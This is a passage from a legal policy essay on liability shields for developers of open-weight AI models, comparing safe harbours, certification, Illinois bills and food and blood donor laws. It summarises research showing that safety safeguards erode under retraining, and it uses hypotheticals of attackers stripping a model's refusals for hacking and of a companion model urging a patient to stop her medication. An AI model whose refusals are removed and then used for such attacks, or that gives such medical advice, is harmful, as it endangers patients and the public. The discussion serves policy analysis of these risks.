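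The hospital patients' families could benefit considerably if the police found the attacker's server. They would no longer have to argue whether easily removed refusals are a defect, or whether an open licence authorises dangerous changes. Under the ARCH Act they would still have to show that the harm was foreseeable, but that should not be difficult when someone removes a model's refusals and uses it for hacking.

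The railway case shows how a compute threshold works as a test of wealth. With $2 million, the volunteers could have paid for about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations at the prices above, roughly a seventieth of the ARCH Act's threshold. The families would therefore lose their strict-liability claim against the volunteers, who couldn't have paid the damages anyway. If the volunteers had built on a frontier developer's published model, the families could have sued that developer for the full $400 million, provided the attack was foreseeable and came within five years of the original release.

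The ARCH Act would make the most difference if a wealthy nonprofit or a state-funded laboratory published a model after careful testing and the model then contributed to hundreds of deaths. The families would probably have no other successful claim, and the bill would let them collect from a developer that could afford to pay, as long as it had carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. If better algorithms let such a laboratory reach the same capabilities with a tenth of the computing power, and it therefore never crossed that threshold, the families would again probably have no successful claim.

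## Making the exemption depend on how the model is released

A rule about how developers release their models could help the woman with epilepsy whose free companion model urged her to stop taking her medicine, whereas limits based on computing power, capability or size of harm would not. Under this rule, the nonprofit that published the model would keep its exemption from strict liability only if it had taken certain steps, such as testing the model's responses to people who mention an illness. If it had skipped those steps, she could claim her $3 million without proving negligence.

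This arrangement is a conditional safe harbour, which protects developers from liability if they meet stated conditions. In the US, legislators would have to combine it with a new strict-liability statute. Product liability already excludes most noncommercial releases, so without the statute their developers would gain little by qualifying.

### How the protection works

The statute has to specify what the developer must do to qualify for the exemption and who checks that it has done so. A public office or private certifier could check before release, which would give the developer certainty. Alternatively, the developer could declare that it has met the conditions, and a court would check only if someone sued. This second approach is cheaper, but a developer might learn years later that its tests were inadequate.

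The narrowest exemption removes strict liability but leaves victims free to sue for negligence. A wider one also requires courts to treat the developer as having taken reasonable care, so an ordinary negligence claim fails too. The widest leaves the developer liable only for reckless or deliberate conduct. Developers could forfeit the exemption by lying about test results, hiding an incident or releasing a model despite knowing of a specific danger.

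In the earlier release example, publishing is worth $20 million to a rich developer and $60 million to others, but full strict liability stops it because of the 1% risk of a $10 billion attack. Suppose a safe harbour removes all liability if the developer spends $2 million on precautions that halve the risk. The developer then publishes, and the release is worth

$20 million + $60 million − $2 million − (0.5% × $10 billion) = $28 million

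to everyone together. If the precautions turn out to be useless, the risk stays at 1%. The developer still publishes, and the release does $22 million more harm than good. The safe harbour is therefore only as good as its conditions, and in either case the developer pays the victims nothing.

The offer is much less attractive to developers with few assets. The protection is worth only $0.5 million to a developer with $50 million in assets, so that developer would not spend $2 million to get it. It is worth $20,000 to a volunteer group with $2 million. Such developers may publish without the protection.

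Hosting sites could put more pressure on uploaders. In a 2025 article on open-source code, Choi compares these sites to food banks and blood banks, and argues that they should have their own duty to look for and remove harmful material. A careful site might then refuse weights that came without the required tests. Choi also suggests that sites verify contributors' identities, which could help victims find a modifier known only by a username. Uploaders could still move to a less careful site.

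### What a developer could be asked to do

The table compares six possible conditions.

| Condition | Effect on carelessness | Help for victims | Could volunteers meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on altered copies | Strong, because the developer learns what others could make of the model | Evidence of what the developer knew | Simple tests, yes; expert tests, only with outside help |
| Staged release | Strong for faults that appear in ordinary use | Some people avoid injury | Yes, if a hosting site can restrict access |
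| Published risk assessment | Moderate, because outsiders can criticise weak testing | A written account to compare with what happened | Yes, in a short form |
| Records that identify the model | Weak alone | Possible proof of which model an attacker used | Yes, for simple records |
| Contact for incidents | Moderate | Warnings, and someone to ask for evidence | Yes, while the project is active |
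| Insurance | Depends on what the insurer checks | Money | Rarely |

Requiring tests on altered copies would change current practice most. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most leading open-weight models do not mention such tests. The only known exception was gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in 2025 after retraining copies for harmful purposes to see what they could do. Other developers may run similar tests privately, but they would have to show the results to qualify for a safe harbour. They would also have less reason to avoid tests whose results could help victims, because they would lose their protection if they didn't test.

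Volunteers could check whether a little retraining makes their model encourage self-harm, but they could not easily find out whether the model would help a trained biologist make a weapon. Haiman Wong's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* (2025), published by the free-market think tank R Street, suggests that Congress fund partnerships between government, companies and universities to develop tools for checking open models. Free access to such tools would make the condition much fairer to small projects.

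In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own servers or to selected researchers, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, describes staged release as part of an initial filter against the most foreseeable harms. An attacker can wait for the weights, so the first stage may reveal little about deliberate misuse. But if the nonprofit had run its companion model on a server for three months, it might have discovered the dangerous advice about medicines while it could still correct every copy.

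If a safe harbour requires developers to publish information, it should specify what they must disclose. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) criticise the EU's AI Act for giving concessions to developers that publish their weights and some documentation but not requiring them to be open about their datasets. A safe harbour could require a developer to state whether it had removed material about dangerous viruses from its training data. The developer could withhold details that would help an attacker, provided that a regulator saw the full version.

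Identifying the model is harder. R Street proposes that repositories keep a permanent record of who changed a model and when. Gomes adds that watermarks, hidden marks in a model's output, can connect the output to its source afterwards but cannot prevent misuse. Neither would help much in the hospital case, because the stranger altered a private copy that no repository recorded, and a short series of commands leaves little room for a watermark. A developer could at least keep a copy of every version it publishes, so that investigators who seize a computer can compare the weights they find there with the published ones.

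Such records lead to compensation only if someone is liable. If the developer has full immunity, the hospital patients' families might prove which model the attacker used and still have nobody to claim from.

A contact for incidents would receive reports, warn businesses that use the model and publish corrections. A volunteer project may need little more than an email address and some attention to provide this. But volunteers leave, so the statute would have to specify whether a project loses the protection if a message goes unanswered five years later.

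Insurance is the only condition that directly provides money, but also the one volunteers are least likely to meet. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI favours requiring AI companies to carry it, partly because insurers would then try to work out the real risks, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

### Whether built-in safeguards survive modification

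A legislature might also require developers to build in safeguards that other people cannot easily remove. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, but most of the recent results are discouraging.

*TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests for comparing open-weight models and defences after various kinds of modification. Defences that developers add after a model's main training largely failed. It also compared base models with versions given further training, including safety training. Any difference in tamper resistance between the two versions went one way in the Llama 3 family and the other way in Qwen3. A regulator therefore can't assume that one type of model is more durable and would have to look at each model's test results.

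*A Few Steps Further* (2026) examined what happens when someone keeps retraining a protected model. It classified fifteen published defences and tested six of them. Protection eroded as training continued. An evaluation that stops early can make a defence look strong, even though an attacker can keep training past that point. Earlier research on two of these defences had found that small changes to the test could overturn the original conclusions.

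Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The models strongly resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. They were also much smaller than the leading models, and a hobbyist who starts from somebody else's weights cannot choose the data used to train them.

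A safe harbour should therefore depend on a measured result, such as what the model can do after an expert team has spent a stated amount of money retraining it, rather than merely on whether the developer installed a recognised safeguard. Regulators would need to raise that amount as retraining became cheaper. If a model failed the test, the developer could keep the weights private or publish them without the safe harbour.

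### Certificates and risk tiers

Public Knowledge, an American group that campaigns for open technology, proposed a safe harbour of this kind to the US government (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024, *Comments of Public Knowledge*). Developers of open models could choose whether to have them tested and certified before release. A certified developer would have met its duty of care and would be treated roughly as leniently as developers of ordinary software. An uncertified developer could still publish, but would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harm.

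This reverses the rule in the revised Directive, which exempts a noncommercial developer even if it has done nothing to make its model safe. It should also be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a licensing requirement, because nobody needs a certificate to publish. The home user would have a strict-liability claim if the nonprofit had no certificate. If it had a certificate and the tests had missed the dangerous advice, she would probably have no claim.

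Garcia and colleagues compare certification to safety standards for cars and medicines, and expect developers to renew their certificates periodically. Renewal is less effective for published weights because, while a regulator can stop sales of a medicine that fails a review, a lapsed certificate would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. The law could limit the developer's loss of protection to copies downloaded after the lapse, but victims would rarely know when an attacker had downloaded one.

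The proposal could also expose hobbyists to unlimited strict liability, such as a student who posted a slightly altered model without a certificate. Garcia and colleagues say, though, that rules should vary with factors such as a developer's computing power and whether it acts commercially. A short declaration might be enough for small models.

R Street's plan is simpler and much less complete. Congress would give developers of lower-risk models, such as educational tools, broad protection when other people misuse them. R Street does not say what would happen in the higher tiers. It recommends testing before release, but only under voluntary guidelines. The tiers would work for a model that does one thing, like identifying diseased cassava leaves, but they are hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same weights can help a schoolchild learn chemistry or help someone misuse it.

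### The bill OpenAI supported

Some American bills would give developers immunity in exchange for disclosure. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if the developers published information about their models. VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that developers would lose this protection if they committed fraud or knowingly misrepresented facts, and that it would not cover non-professional use. The Act would therefore not affect the home user's claim. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised on the bill, tentatively endorsed it but worried that companies could redact too much. A company could also keep its information secret and accept liability.

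Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI publicly supported in April 2026, would protect developers from liability for much larger disasters. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or over $100 million of computing. A developer of such a model would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

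To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report summarising its tests. It could redact both documents to protect trade secrets. It would not have to publish either document if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements for advanced models or by letting a federal agency test its models. Without one of these arrangements, nobody would have to check the protocol before release.

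The bill does not require tests on altered copies, although the protocol must cover risks from the model's distribution. Only developers that deploy a model themselves must describe how they will monitor it, so a company that just published the weights would not have to.

The bill reverses the ARCH Act's sharp cutoff, so greater harm can end a developer's liability. A careless but not reckless developer could owe $99 million if its model helps someone make a chemical weapon that kills 99 people and seriously hurts nobody else, but it would owe nothing if the weapon killed 100. The computing-power threshold makes this worse because it reserves the protection for developers that can usually afford to pay. A university that trained a smaller model would remain liable for its carelessness.

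OpenAI told Illinois legislators that it wanted to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" (quoted by PPC Land). That is a reason for states to adopt the same safety rules, but it doesn't explain why victims should lose their claims. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Lior told Munis it would be very hard to prove a company had acted intentionally. Weil objected that developers would get almost complete protection in return for very little.

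The sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, soon said the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, the day of its latest committee deadline, according to its official history (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed it in committee in July.

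Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). It requires large AI companies to have plans for reducing risk and, as Edinger (2026) explains in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, to undergo yearly independent audits of their safety practices. Such audits could provide the outside checking that SB 3444 mostly lacked. OpenAI's position also seems to have shifted since, judging by the liability framework Altman suggested after the Hugging Face break-in.

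### Lessons from donated food and blood

American legislators have long protected people who give things away. In 1977 California passed a law protecting food donors, and within ten years all fifty states had one. Choi shows that these laws set different standards, but none gave donors complete immunity. The federal Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act of 1996 protects people who donate "apparently wholesome food" in good faith, unless they cause injury through gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Gross negligence is especially serious carelessness, and it is easier to prove than recklessness.

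The protection seems to have done victims little harm. In 2006, a legal scholar found no documented lawsuit against a food donor before or after the Act, although companies such as Walmart had feared being sued. A similar statute might reassure a volunteer who publishes a small, harmless model. It is harder to justify for models capable of mass injury, because one case could involve hundreds of victims.

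Food donors also have detailed safety codes for judging when food is unfit to eat. Choi points out that software has no equally mature safety codes, so a rule protecting everyone who complied in good faith would be hard to apply. If lawmakers want to copy the food statutes, Choi thinks a gross-negligence test is more practical, because it only requires developers to avoid obviously bad practices. The home user might then lose, since a developer's failure to test for medical advice may be careless without being grossly careless.

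Choi considers blood a closer comparison. Nearly every state bars strict-liability claims over contaminated blood but lets patients sue for negligence. In those suits, some courts accept compliance with the industry's usual standards as a complete defence, while others let a jury find that the whole industry was careless.

That difference matters when a safe harbour relies on standards that developers write themselves. Researchers had a cheap way to remove hepatitis B from blood plasma by the late 1960s, but the industry did not commonly use it until the early 1980s. The legal scholar George Conk argues that the laws protecting blood suppliers slowed the adoption of safer heat treatment. A safe harbour for AI could similarly slow the adoption of better tests if it kept protecting developers who used outdated ones.

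### Knowledge and control

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, proposes as a general principle that rules on open technology should match each party's duties to what it actually knows and controls, and should not broadly require developers to police what others do with their work. Slater does not want open projects exempted from regulation altogether.

California's law on age checks shows why basing an exemption on how software is released is attractive. The law required operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup. Apple can do that, but some free operating systems are made by volunteers and have no central accounts. Legislators revised the law to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it.

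The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also distinguishes between roles. It largely exempts free software supplied noncommercially, but places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report certain problems, but regulators cannot fine them. Most of the Act applies from December 2027.

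A similar steward for AI could run tests, keep records and answer incident reports for many volunteer projects, so those projects could realistically meet several of the conditions above. It would not ensure that injured people are paid. The Cyber Resilience Act does not create a compensation scheme for them, and a foundation might have no more money than the projects it supports.

One objection to Slater is that a developer who publishes weights has chosen to give up control. A zookeeper who opens a tiger's cage cannot control the tiger afterwards, but no court would accept that as an excuse. The age-check example does not answer this objection, because a volunteer who distributes an operating system without accounts has not created a danger by leaving them out. When a model can attack hospitals, the lack of control over it is a large part of what makes its release dangerous.

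Most models are less dangerous than tigers, however, and they are useful to hospitals and farmers because the developer does not control them. Publishing a model is careless only if the danger outweighs such benefits.

Slater's principle works best if courts apply it at the moment before publication, when the developer fully controls whether to publish and can learn a great deal by testing. It is reasonable to hold the developer responsible for that decision, but much less reasonable to require it to monitor private copies a year later. Modifiers and hosting sites would have their own duties, because modifiers control the changes they make and sites control what they continue to distribute.

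Actual knowledge is too narrow a test. It would cover the volunteers in the railway case, who ignored a warning, but not a group that had avoided learning the same thing by never running tests. The law should also count what a developer would have known if it had tested properly. The licence-based exclusion in California's age law would also be a poor model for liability, because the company in the hospital case could escape responsibility for a dangerous commercial release by choosing a sufficiently open licence.

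### Shields that leave victims unpaid

Who should take precautions depends partly on who has knowledge and control, but those people may have no money to pay damages. A liability shield can therefore encourage care and still leave victims without compensation. The table shows what claim a bystander would have against a noncommercial developer under different rules, assuming the bystander can prove which model caused the injury.

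| Rule | Careful developer | Careless developer | Reckless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present EU exemption | None | Negligence | Negligence |
| Safe harbour from strict liability only | None if it met the conditions | Negligence, and strict liability if it missed a condition | Negligence, and strict liability if it missed a condition |
| Public Knowledge's certificate | None if certified | Probably none if certified; strict liability if not | Unclear if certified; strict liability if not |
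| Food-donation rule applied to models | None | None, unless grossly negligent | Negligence |
| SB 3444, for critical harms | None | None if it met the conditions | Ordinary claims remain |

The safe harbour from strict liability gives the best incentives of the five. Developers have a reason to meet the conditions, and those that do can still be liable if they are careless in some other way. But if a developer met every condition and took reasonable care, its victims get nothing. The food-donation rule and SB 3444 are worse for victims because they also remove claims for ordinary carelessness. In the railway case, most of these rules would not protect the volunteers, because they knew of the danger, but each family would still receive only $5,000.

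A legislature could include a payment into a victims' fund among the conditions for the exemption. In the release example, the careful developer keeps $18 million after paying for precautions, and the remaining expected harm is $50 million. The developer would accept a charge of up to $18 million but would not publish if it had to pay the full $50 million, so the fund would have to collect at least $32 million elsewhere. The people and businesses that gain $60 million from the model could afford that, but the legislature would have to find a way to charge them for something they can download free.
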